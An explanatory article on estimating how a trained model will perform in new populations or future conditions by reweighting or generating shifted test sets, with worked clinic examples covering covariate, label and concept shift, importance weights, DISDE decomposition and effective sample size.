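# Building shifted test sets to predict how a trained model will perform in other populations and future conditions

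## What is a shifted test set, and why would anyone build one?

A shifted test set is a collection of test cases that someone has altered, reweighted or generated to represent a population or situation other than the one the original cases came from. People build such sets to estimate how well a machine-learning model will perform in another hospital, another country or a future year, before anyone has collected labelled data (cases with a recorded true outcome) from that setting.

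### What a test score measures

A trained model is a rule that a computer has fitted to examples. Each example pairs some inputs, written X (such as a patient's age, blood pressure and lab results), with an outcome, written Y (whether the patient has the disease). The model uses the inputs of a new case to guess its outcome. Developers keep some examples out of training and use them only to check how good the guesses are. These examples are called the held-out test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

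A loss function ℓ attaches a penalty to each guess, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Averaging the penalty over the n test cases gives the empirical error of a model f:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Developers care about a different quantity, the expected loss R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average penalty over an endless supply of new cases. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for reading the empirical error as a measurement of the expected loss. The test cases must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be drawn independently from a single distribution, meaning one fixed pattern of how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. There must also be enough test cases.

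The E in the formula is an average over that one distribution. An accuracy of 88% at a clinic therefore depends on both the model and the clinic's patients, and does not guarantee the same accuracy for patients elsewhere.

Medical prediction models tend to score lower when researchers test them on a different population, which is called external validation. Few papers report such a test. In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) ran a keyword search over 4,354 publications on clinical prediction models from 2025 and found an external validation in the abstracts of 604, about 14%. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. According to the review *Artificial intelligence models for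 predicting acute kidney injury*, the AUROC of models for this condition often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 in outside cohorts. The drop can be much larger. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, a simple model for detecting heart murmurs in sound recordings scored 0.690 on its home data and 0.324 on one outside dataset.

But there is no standard amount by which performance drops in a new place. When Alpers and Westphal trained models to predict death within 14 days of a stroke and tested them across five European countries, the average change in performance in a new country was only −0.012 (95% confidence interval −0.051 to 0.028). The results varied considerably between countries, so predicting how a model will perform in a particular place requires evidence about that place.

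Often nobody can collect labelled cases from the population or period in which a model will be used, though that would be the obvious way to test it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes the charge, and of a loan default only months after the loan. For medical images, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that large labelled collections may not exist for rare conditions, new scanners or single clinics. Testing a model for use next year would require cases that do not exist yet.

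### A clinic with too few older patients

Suppose a clinic's test set holds 1,000 patients. Of these, 900 are under 65, and the model is right on 90% of them. The other 100 are over 65, and there it is right on 70%. Overall accuracy is

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%.

The clinic now wants to use the model in a town where half the patients are over 65. If nothing else changes, accuracy there will be

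0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%.

The model is unchanged, and it is no worse at judging any individual patient. The second sum uses the simplest kind of shifted test set, which keeps the same 1,000 people but counts each older patient nine times as much as each younger one.

"If nothing else changes" is a strong assumption. The town's over-65s might average 85 years old while the clinic's average 68, or the town's doctors might diagnose the disease by a different rule. Either difference would make the calculation unreliable, even if the age split were still half and half.

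### Three kinds of shift

The source distribution is the one the available labelled test data came from (here, the clinic). The target distribution is the one the model will be used on (the town). Researchers sort the differences between them by which part stays fixed.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs X changes, but the relation of outcome to inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but what counts as a cat or a dog has not changed.

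Under *label shift*, the frequency of the outcomes Y changes, but P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs X for each outcome, stays the same. During flu season, for example, more people have flu, but it causes the same fever and cough.

*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same inputs now have a different correct answer. The textbook gives an everyday example: the same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States. Sontag gives a medical one in *Dataset Shift*, a lecture at MIT. In 1997, the diagnostic threshold for diabetes dropped from 140 to 126 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of fasting blood plasma, so a patient at 130 was now classed as diabetic.

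Covariate shift is also called "population drift", and label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift". *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) gives these alternative names and reports that critics find assuming only one of these shifts too narrow for common tasks. Real changes often involve both.

Some assumption is unavoidable, though. The textbook chapter gives an example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. A classifier's accuracy would fall from 95% to 5%, and nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. Sontag's slides call the general problem "not well-posed" without further assumptions or information about the target.

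### What the tester knows about the target

How someone can build a shifted test set depends mostly on how much they know about the target.

Sometimes testers have *unlabelled target cases*, as when the town has sent its patient records but nobody knows yet who is ill. They can then compare the two sets of records in full and give more weight to clinic patients who resemble the town's (the "importance weights" of the statistical literature). They can also match each target record to a labelled source record and use that record's outcome. Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence, without a test set. Most classifiers attach a probability to each guess. If those probabilities are accurate, their average over the unlabelled cases estimates the model's accuracy, so a model that is 90% sure on half the town's patients and 70% sure on the other half should be right on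 about 80%. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) first adjusts the probabilities, separately for each outcome class, until they match the known results on labelled source data. The method assumes that this adjustment still holds in the target.

Often the tester has only *a few summary figures* for the target population, such as the age distribution from a census, as in the clinic example. The tester can reweight by age group, as above, or discard cases until the ages match, which in the clinic would mean throwing away 800 of the 900 younger patients. The tester can also use a generator, a model trained to produce artificial cases that resemble real ones. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) draws the known features from the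 target's figures and uses a generator to fill in the rest of each record. X_c denotes the variables with known figures, and X_c̄ denotes all the others, which may include the outcome. The method replaces the distribution of X_c and keeps P(X_c̄ | X_c) as it was in the source. Setting X_c to all the inputs gives covariate shift, and setting it to the outcome gives label shift. If X_c is age alone, "nothing else changes" in the clinic means that among people of a given age, everything else about them is distributed as before.

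Sometimes the tester has only a guess about the future. With no target to match, the tester can't reweight the data and instead picks changes to try. Van Breugel and colleagues move the average of one feature up and down by varying amounts and record the model's accuracy at each step. Other testers alter images, or search for the plausible change that would hurt the model most. The result is always conditional. It estimates how accurate the model would be if, for example, patients were ten years older, but not how likely that change is.

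These categories overlap a little in practice. Stammel and colleagues make "what if" X-rays, which show how a patient's image might have looked on another manufacturer's scanner. They trained their generator on real images from that scanner, without diagnoses, so the method needs unlabelled target data even though its output seems purely hypothetical.

### What one can ask of a shifted test

The hardest question to answer is about the *level* of performance, such as whether accuracy in the town will be 80%. A hospital needs that number to plan for missed diagnoses. Other questions concern only a *trend*, such as whether accuracy will rise or fall, whether an older population or a new blood analyser would lower accuracy more, or which of several models will do best in the new place.

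The model that performs best on the source data may not be the best one for the target population. Suppose the clinic currently uses model A, and an alternative, model B, is right on 86% of younger patients and 82% of older ones. On the clinic's own mix of patients, A is more accurate, at 88% to B's 85.6%. In the town, B is more accurate, at 84% to A's 80%. An administrator could still choose the right model for the town if both estimates were several points too high, provided their order was correct. Van Breugel and colleagues suggest that a shifted test can be informative about trends even when its absolute estimates are off, but that claim needs its own evidence.

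### Scoring the predictions

When labelled target data do arrive, researchers can compare prediction with reality. They use several measures, and a method can look excellent on one and poor on another. Here are invented results for four models, in per cent:

| Model | Source accuracy | Predicted target accuracy | Real target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 80 | 73 |
| B | 86 | 84 | 76 |
| C | 84 | 78 | 74 |
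| D | 80 | 75 | 66 |

The *mean absolute error* is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. Here the errors are 7, 8, 4 and 9 points, so it is 7 points. It measures how well the shifted test predicts the level of accuracy. A sensible baseline for comparison is the forecast that accuracy will not change, which Leest and colleagues use. In the table, that forecast is off by 12.25 points on average, so the shifted test was useful even though all its predictions were too high.

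*Agreement in sign* is the share of cases where the predicted and actual changes go in the same direction. All four models were predicted to get worse and all four did, so agreement was 100%. A high score is easy to get when nearly every model gets worse, and here someone with no data would also have scored 100% by always predicting a decline.

*Pearson correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the pairs of predicted and real values lie along a straight line. It is 1 whenever they lie exactly on a rising line, so predictions that are all 20 points too high can still have a correlation of 1. In the table it is 0.87. *ALSA* (2025), a paper on estimating accuracy without labels, reports it alongside R², which measures the fit to the line where predicted equals real. For the four models R² is about −2.7. It is negative because predicting the real average of 72.25% for every model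 would have been closer to the real values.

*Rank correlation* ignores the sizes of the numbers and compares only the two orderings. Spearman's rho, in the form *H2RBench* (2026) gives for robot tests, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1)),

where N is the number of models and dᵢ the difference between model i's predicted and real rank. The prediction had A second and C third, and in reality they changed places, so Σ dᵢ² = 2 and ρ = 0.8. Kendall's tau counts pairs. Of the six possible pairs of models, five come out in the right order and one in the wrong order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

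Neither coefficient accounts for how much the swapped models differ in real performance. A and C differ by only one point, so confusing them hardly matters. Robotics researchers therefore add the *mean maximum rank violation*. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) defines a model's maximum rank violation as the largest real performance gap between it and any model that the prediction placed on the wrong side of it, and averages this over the models. In the table, the violation is 1 point each for A and C and 0 for B and D, so the mean is 0.5 points. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the only violation was a predicted tie between two robot control programs whose real success counts differed by one.

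Pearson and rank correlation can differ widely on real data. Stammel and colleagues trained 18 pneumonia detectors, nine on X-rays from each of two scanner makes, and predicted how each detector's performance would change on the other make. The predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 but a Kendall's tau of only 0.49. Performance dropped substantially in one direction and improved in the other, so the results probably form two well-separated clusters, which is enough to produce a high Pearson correlation. The 18 detectors form 153 pairs, 81 of which match a detector from one cluster with a detector from the other. A test that ordered all 81 of those pairs correctly and ordered the detectors within each cluster at random would have an average tau of 81/153, or 0.53. A tau of 0.49 is therefore what one might see from a test that is very good at distinguishing the two scanner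 changes but nearly useless for choosing among detectors that face the same one.

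## What has to be assumed about the shift, and how often does the assumption hold?

The forecast of 80% accuracy in the town depends on the model being right for 70% of the older patients there, as it is at the clinic. Nobody can check this without diagnoses from the town, however many unlabelled records it sends.

### Two towns with identical records

Imagine two possible towns. Each has 1,000 patients, half of them over 65, and in each the model is right on 90% of the younger half. In one town it is right on 70% of the older patients, so overall accuracy is 80%. In the other it is right on only 60% of them, and overall accuracy is

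0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%.

The patients in the two towns can match one for one in age, blood pressure and every lab value, even though the model is 80% accurate in one town and 75% accurate in the other. The model then makes the same predictions with the same confidence in both. The towns differ only in the diagnoses of 50 older patients, which the model gets right in the first town and wrong in the second.

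A method that uses only the clinic's data and a town's unlabelled records must therefore give the same estimate for both towns. An estimate of 80% is 5 points too high for one of them. An estimate of 77.5% is off by 2.5 points in both, which is the smallest possible worst-case error. The 60% was arbitrary. If the older patients' diagnoses could change without limit, the model might be right on none or all of them, and overall accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 95%.

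Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, make this argument in general form. Writing p_s for probabilities in the source and p_t for those in the target, the target accuracy of a model f is

A_t = Σ_x p_t(x) · p_t(Y = f(x) | x).

Unlabelled target cases show p_t(x) but not how often the model's prediction is correct for a given x, so estimating that requires an assumption.

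The 75% town could be an ordinary place. Suppose the model is right on 75% of older non-smokers and 50% of older smokers, and the records don't mention smoking. If 20% of the clinic's older patients smoke, accuracy among them is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%. If 60% of the town's older patients smoke, accuracy there is 60%. Neither smokers nor non-smokers differ between the clinic and the town. P(Y|X) changes only because X leaves out smoking, and if smoking has no effect on the recorded inputs, the change can't be detected from them.

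### Choosing what stays fixed

The usual way to fill the gap is the assumption behind van Breugel and colleagues' generator: the distribution of some variables X_c may change, while that of all the others, X_c̄, stays fixed given X_c. The assumed target distribution is then a product:

p_t(x, y) = p_t(x_c) · p_s(x_c̄ | x_c).

Dividing this by the source distribution, which is p_s(x_c) · p_s(x_c̄ | x_c), cancels the shared factor and leaves the importance weight:

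w(x_c) = p_t(x_c) / p_s(x_c).

The expected loss in the target is then the weighted average E_s[w(X_c) · ℓ(f(X), Y)], which can be computed from source cases alone. With X_c as age group, an older clinic patient gets the weight 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a younger one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, so each older patient counts nine times as much as a younger one, the same ratio used in the 80% forecast.

If X_c contains all the inputs, the product becomes p_t(x) · p_s(y|x), the formula for covariate shift. If X_c contains only the outcome, the product becomes p_t(y) · p_s(x|y), the formula for label shift.

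These two assumptions usually contradict each other. Suppose 5% of a doctor's patients have flu in summer, and a patient with a fever has a 20% chance of having it. In winter 20% of patients have flu, and flu causes fever as often as before. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the same fever now has a 54% chance of flu. A tester who assumed covariate shift would still put the chance at 20%.

Statisticians have looked for assumptions that let both distributions change. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) combines a weight for the covariates with a weight for the outcome. This reduces to covariate shift when the outcome weight is constant and to label shift when the covariate weight is constant.

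### When the outcome and a few inputs change together

Chen and colleagues propose a different compromise, which they call *sparse joint shift*. The outcome and a small set of inputs x_I may change together in any way, while the remaining inputs keep their distribution given those:

p_t(x_rest | x_I, y) = p_s(x_rest | x_I, y).

In the general product, X_c is now the outcome plus a few inputs. One example is a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but within each state the customers who leave look like those who left before.

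Target outcomes are missing here too, so it may seem odd that anyone could learn how their frequency has changed. A blood test shows how it works. Suppose that at the clinic 80% of sick over-65s test positive and 10% of healthy ones do, and assume that both rates hold in the town. If a share q of the town's over-65s is sick, the share who test positive is

0.8q + 0.1(1 − q).

The town's records include the test results. If 45% of the over-65s tested positive, q must be 0.5. Repeating this calculation for younger patients gives the joint distribution of age and disease without requiring any diagnoses.

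The calculation fails if sick and healthy people test positive equally often, because every value of q then fits. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. For each outcome, the remaining inputs must have a distribution that no weighted combination of the other outcomes' distributions can reproduce (linear independence). The tester also doesn't know which inputs changed, so the condition has to hold for every other set of inputs that might have changed. If more than half of the inputs may change, the true set and another candidate set can together cover all the inputs, leaving no stable input to tell them apart. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) adds a similar result, which extends a standard label-shift method that uses the classifier's known error rates.

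The argument about the two towns still holds, because the assumption only rules out one of the towns and can rule out the wrong one. If 70% of the town's over-65s are sick but the test detects only 60% of them, the share testing positive is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, which is again 45%. The tester would still conclude that half of the over-65s are sick.

An experiment with COVID-19 test records shows how much the choice of assumption matters. Chen and colleagues divided people into a younger and an older group and built a source set in which 40% of each age group tested positive. In the target set, they raised this to 50% for the younger group and 80% for the older one to simulate a new variant affecting older people more. The model's accuracy differed by 15.5 percentage points between the two sets. Their method, SEES, estimated a gap of 16.7 points, while a method that assumes label shift estimated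 26.3 and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6. All three methods used the same data, but the simulated change was exactly the kind SEES assumes.

The test on real changes is therefore more informative. The authors trained a model in one state or year, estimated the change in its accuracy in another, and compared the estimate with the truth. The root mean square errors, in percentage points, were:

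| Dataset | SEES, continuous version | SEES, discrete version | Label-shift method | Covariate-shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (between states) | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income (between states) | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance (between years) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES did better almost everywhere, although its discrete version was slightly worse than the label-shift method on the insurance data. In simulations, its error often grew as more inputs changed along with the outcome.

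### Overlap

Every one of these products also needs overlap, meaning that any value of X_c that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. Suppose a tenth of the town's patients are over 85 and the clinic has none. Their importance weight would be 0.1 divided by zero, and there are no clinic records to apply it to, so the weighted average describes only the other nine tenths of the town's patients. If the model is right on 80% of those, its true accuracy in the town could be anywhere from 72% to 82%, depending on how it does on patients over 85.

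Overlap can also exist in principle but be nearly useless in practice. Suppose ages follow bell curves centred on 50 at the clinic and 60 in the town, both with a standard deviation of 10 years. The weight is then 1.6 for a patient of 60, 20 for one of 85 and 55 for one of 95, and it keeps growing with age. Many proofs about covariate shift assume that the weights have an upper limit. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) drops that assumption because even simple pairs of bell curves violate it. Its algorithm counts any case whose weight exceeds a set ceiling as zero.

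Without overlap, it is meaningless to ask whether P(Y|X) has changed, because the source has no P(Y|X) for patients who never appear in it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) calls the usual measure of concept shift "ill-defined" here and proposes a replacement that can be estimated from finite samples.

Adding variables to X_c involves a trade-off. Including smoking would remove one reason for P(Y|X) to change, but the clinic's data would then need to include older smokers as well as older patients. With twenty variables, the data would need to include every combination of their values found in the town. Label shift is appealing partly because the source needs to contain only the outcomes that occur in the target.

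### What the data can test

A tester can roughly check overlap using target records that have no labels. The tester trains a classifier to predict whether a record comes from the source or the target, then looks for target records that the classifier assigns to the target with near certainty.

They can also refute some assumptions about what stays fixed. If X_c is age alone, people of the same age should have the same distribution of other inputs in both places. A tester could refute this by finding that the town's over-65s have higher blood pressure than the clinic's, although a recalibrated instrument could produce the same difference among identical patients. Label shift can be refuted too. If 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people test positive, no mixture of the two can produce a positive rate of 90%, so observing that rate would rule out label shift. A rate of 45% would be compatible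 with label shift but wouldn't confirm it.

Covariate shift with all the inputs in X_c, by contrast, places no restriction on the target's inputs, so only target outcomes can provide evidence against it. Chen and colleagues report that it is the most widely adopted assumption.

*Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a simulation that uses the exact weights, so there is no error from estimating them. These weights can in principle correct the estimate when there is no concept shift, but even exact weights don't correct for a difference between places in the rule linking inputs to outcomes.

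Researchers can test these assumptions directly with a few labelled target cases, provided those are not just the cases that somebody chose to investigate. Most of what researchers know about how often the assumptions hold comes from studying past shifts for which target labels exist.

### Splitting a drop in performance

Learning from such data requires separating the drop in performance caused by a change in X from the drop caused by a change in P(Y|X). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for this called DISDE. It needs labelled cases from both places, so it can explain a drop but not forecast one.

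Let R_s(x) be the model's average loss on source cases with inputs x, and R_t(x) the same for target cases. Only where both places have such cases can anyone compare the two. DISDE therefore defines a shared distribution of inputs, which is high where source and target are both common:

p_shared(x) ∝ p_s(x) p_t(x) / (p_s(x) + p_t(x)).

The total change in loss is then a sum of three steps:

- from the source inputs to the shared inputs, E_shared[R_s] − E_s[R_s];
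- from the source's P(Y|X) to the target's on the shared inputs, E_shared[R_t − R_s];
- from the shared inputs to the target inputs, E_t[R_t] − E_shared[R_t].

The middle step is the part due to P(Y|X), and the other two count as the part due to X. To estimate these parts, the tester trains a classifier to tell source from target and gives more weight to the cases the classifier can't clearly assign to either. The same split works with other variables in place of X, and using Y lets the tester diagnose label shift.

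When DISDE is applied to the clinic and the town where accuracy was 75%, with age group as the only input, the shared population is 79% younger and 21% older. Accuracy falls from 88% on the clinic's patients to 85.9% on this mix, then to 83.8% when accuracy among older patients drops from 70% to 60%, and finally to 75% on the town's mix. DISDE therefore attributes about 2 of the 13 lost points to P(Y|X), but the change in P(Y|X) alone made the original forecast for the town, 80%, 5 points too high. The two figures differ because older patients, the only ones affected, make up half of the town but only a fifth of the shared population. If the change had affected younger patients instead, DISDE would have given it more weight than it had in the town. Cai and colleagues report that their conclusions were not very sensitive to which of several shared distributions they used, but the loss that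 DISDE attributes to P(Y|X) is still not the same as the error in a forecast from a reweighted test set.

DISDE was tested on drops in accuracy whose cause was known. In one trial, a model was trained on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, with education deliberately left out of the inputs. It was right on 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the drop to a change in P(Y|X), and adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another trial, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and DISDE correctly attributed the drop to a change in the distribution of the inputs. Retraining on reweighted data then raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%.

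### How often P(Y|X) changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used DISDE to measure how common concept shift is in tables of data. Their testbed, WhyShift, draws on five datasets: three from the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau, one of taxi rides and one of road accidents. They trained 22 kinds of model in some 86,000 configurations. For each pair of places or years they took the best version of one strong method, XGBoost, and split its drop in accuracy. These are the seven pairs they present in detail:

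| Prediction task | Source → target | Drop (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Changed address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
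| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

These pairs were chosen to show a wide range. The last one was made for the study by resampling people by age, because changes in X dominated in so few of the natural pairs.

The main result is that concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The exact figure is uncertain because Liu and colleagues give 80% in their introduction, and they use 169 both for the number of possible pairs and for the number with large drops. Neither 87.2% nor the 70.2% they report for a stricter cut-off is a whole number of pairs out of 169, so the number of large drops was probably smaller. The result doesn't cover pairs in which accuracy held up, where covariate shift may have been a good assumption. It does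 mean that when a model for this kind of data fails badly in a new place, reweighting by the inputs would usually have missed much of the failure.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the assumption fails mainly because variables are missing. In Puerto Rico, the failure was concentrated among college-educated people in jobs such as management and education. Guessing that language played a part, the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the survey, and the drop in performance shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota, so a variable that helps the assumption hold for one target may not help for another.

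In an August 2025 revision of WhyShift, which covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, Liu and colleagues again found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most prevalent. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that reweighting for covariate shift or label shift could not by itself explain the performance drops it examined. It also identified 87 cases of concept shift between US states in income prediction, and found that correcting the model for a small number of features often recovered most of the loss. That is encouraging for anyone who can get some target labels, but it doesn't prove that the real-world change was confined to those features. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) searches for subgroups with a large performance drop, which an average over the whole population can hide.

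These studies are not fully independent, because much of their evidence, including the employment example in DISDE, comes from US census data. WhyShift has no medical data. We can't tell from these results whether age alone is a better or worse guide to income in Puerto Rico than to kidney disease in the next town.

Images may be a more favourable case. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the picture contains most of what determines the label, and Liu and colleagues expect P(Y|X) to change less. But many methods compare images through a neural network's internal summary of them, and the relation between summary and label can change even if the relation between picture and label doesn't. Cai and colleagues found this in satellite photographs, using a network trained to produce summaries that look alike in source and target. Compared with an ordinary network, it lost less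 accuracy from changes in the summaries but much more from changes in the relation between summary and label, and overall it did no better.

### Can the visible change predict the hidden one?

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, found that the observed change in the inputs can give a tester an idea of how much P(Y|X) has changed. They used data from two projects in which laboratories around the world repeated the same social-science experiments, 680 studies at 65 sites in total. For each pair of sites, they took the full data from the first site and only the participants' characteristics (such as age, gender and education) from the second. They then predicted the result at the second site, with an interval meant to contain it 95% of the time.

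Intervals that adjusted for the participants' characteristics contained the result too rarely, sometimes less often than intervals that ignored the differences between sites. Jin and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lu and colleagues from welfare-to-work experiments, where differences in such characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. They also cite Kern and colleagues, who found that adjustment gave the right answer on average across many sites. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so that finding gives little assurance about a prediction for one particular town.

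Jin and colleagues then measured both kinds of change on a common scale. For the inputs, they took the difference in each characteristic's average, divided it by that characteristic's standard deviation in the source, and combined the L results:

t_X = √[ (1/L) Σ (E_t[X_ℓ] − E_s[X_ℓ])² / Var_s(X_ℓ) ].

For the hidden part, let φ be the quantity whose average one wants to predict, and φ_s(X) its average in the source among people with inputs X. The hidden change is

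|E_t[φ − φ_s(X)]| / sd_s(φ − φ_s(X)).

On this scale, the hidden change was smaller than t_X most of the time. Prediction intervals based on that rule, which extend t_X · sd_s(φ − φ_s(X)) to either side of the reweighted estimate, reached the intended 95% coverage in most cases and were much narrower than intervals based on the worst possible change in P(Y|X). With measures that lacked the standardisation, the pattern disappeared or the intervals became much wider.

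Their explanation is a model of *random shift*, in which the population is divided into many small groups of equal size, and each group grows or shrinks a little by chance. Recorded and unrecorded traits shift by similar amounts because these changes don't depend on whether a trait was recorded. The result of an experiment shifts somewhat less, because part of its variation comes from who received the treatment, and the experimenters set the probability of treatment.

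The formula allows φ to be a model's correctness, though Jin and colleagues didn't test that use. Suppose the town differed from the clinic only by chance, with 13% of patients over 65 instead of 10%. Then t_X is 0.03/0.3 = 0.1, the standard deviation of correctness within age groups is 0.32, and the forecast is 87.4% plus or minus 3.2 points. This interval is probably too narrow, because no experimenter holds part of accuracy fixed. Without that control, the random-shift model implies that the hidden change exceeds t_X in about a third of cases, even when t_X is calculated from many characteristics. It is less reliable when calculated from only one, as it is here.

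Later papers have adopted the random-shift model. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies it to changes over time, calls it a strong assumption and cites evidence for it from replication studies. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) adds evidence from another field, where differences between stores roughly followed the bell curve that the model predicts and varied more than sampling error alone would explain.

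Jin and colleagues limit their claim to sites that try to do the same thing and differ by accident. They say the model may fail when the participants change from university students to middle-aged people. The original town, where half the patients are over 65, involves a similar change. For that town, t_X is 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, and the rule gives a forecast of 80% plus or minus 43 points.

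## How can an existing test set be reweighted to represent another population?

The forecast of 80% accuracy in the town came from counting each older clinic patient nine times as much as each younger one. Testers can work out such weights by hand for two age groups, but medical records contain dozens of inputs, so in practice they have to estimate the weights from data. Very unequal weights also make a forecast less precise, sometimes too imprecise to be useful.

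### Why weighting works

Assume covariate shift and overlap. The model's average loss on patients with inputs x, written L(x), is then the same in both places, and every kind of town patient also appears at the clinic. The target loss is the average of L(x) over the target's patients. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_s(x) turns it into an average over the source's patients:

E_t[ℓ] = Σ_x p_t(x) · L(x) = Σ_x p_s(x) · (p_t(x) / p_s(x)) · L(x) = E_s[w(X) · ℓ].

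The tester estimates the model's average loss in the target population by computing Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ over the labelled source cases, where wᵢ is the importance weight of case i and ℓᵢ is the model's loss on it. The same formula gives accuracy if ℓᵢ is replaced by 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At the clinic, the 810 correct predictions for younger patients count 0.556 each and the 70 correct predictions for older patients count 5 each. The weighted total is 450 + 350 = 800 out of 1,000, so the estimated accuracy is 80%.

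*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) shows that the identity holds even for a model that misrepresents how the outcome depends on the inputs. In the paper's terms, an input is a "prediction error modifier" if the model's average error varies with it. Age is a prediction error modifier at the clinic. If the model were right on 88% of both age groups, the town's age mix would make no difference to its accuracy.

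In the simulation, prediction errors grew with the value of one input, and high values were more common in the target population. One model's mean squared error was 22.5 in the source and 45.8 in the target, and the weighted estimate averaged 45.8 over 10,000 runs. The simulated data satisfied both assumptions by design, so this result confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence that real populations satisfy them.

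### Getting the weights from a classifier

Estimating p_t(x) and p_s(x) separately is hard when x contains many variables. The usual shortcut is to train a second classifier, using inputs alone, to tell target records from source records. Let h(x) be its estimate of the probability that a record with inputs x comes from the target. In a pool of n_s source records and n_t target records, Bayes' rule gives

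h(x) / (1 − h(x)) = (n_t · p_t(x)) / (n_s · p_s(x)),

and therefore

w(x) = (n_s / n_t) · h(x) / (1 − h(x)).

Suppose the town sends 500 records, half of them from older patients. The pool then contains 100 older patients from the clinic and 250 from the town, so the odds that an older patient's record comes from the town are 2.5. Multiplying these odds by 1,000/500 gives the weight of 5. For younger patients, the same calculation gives 250/900 × 2 = 0.556.

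This classifier's probabilities have to be right, even if it can't tell the populations apart well. If the populations are alike, it can do no better than guess, and every weight is close to 1. If it separates them perfectly, every source record gets a weight near zero, which leaves nothing to average. Any error in h carries over to the weights, and *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that reweighting can do poorly when the model for the ratio is badly estimated. Other methods choose weights without a classifier, for instance so that the averages of many features in the weighted source match those in the target.

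Testers who prefer an unweighted test set, perhaps because their software can't handle weights, can use rejection sampling. This method keeps each source case with probability w(x)/w_max, where w_max is the largest weight, so the remaining cases follow the target distribution p_t(x) = p_s(x) · w(x). At the clinic, every older patient stays and each younger patient stays with probability 0.556/5, or one in nine. This leaves about 100 patients in each age group and discards about 800 labelled cases.

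### The price of unequal weights

The effective sample size measures how much information survives the weighting:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For the clinic, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 900 × 0.309 + 100 × 25 = 2,778, so n_eff is 1,000,000/2,778, or 360. The 1,000 weighted patients give about as much information as 360 equally weighted patients would.

The standard error shows where the loss comes from. On the clinic's own mix it is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000), or 1.0 percentage point. In the forecast for the town, half the weight rests on the 900 younger patients, whose accuracy has a standard error of 1.00 point, and half on the 100 older ones, whose accuracy has a standard error of 4.58 points. Together they give

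√[(0.5 × 1.00)² + (0.5 × 4.58)²] ≈ 2.3 points.

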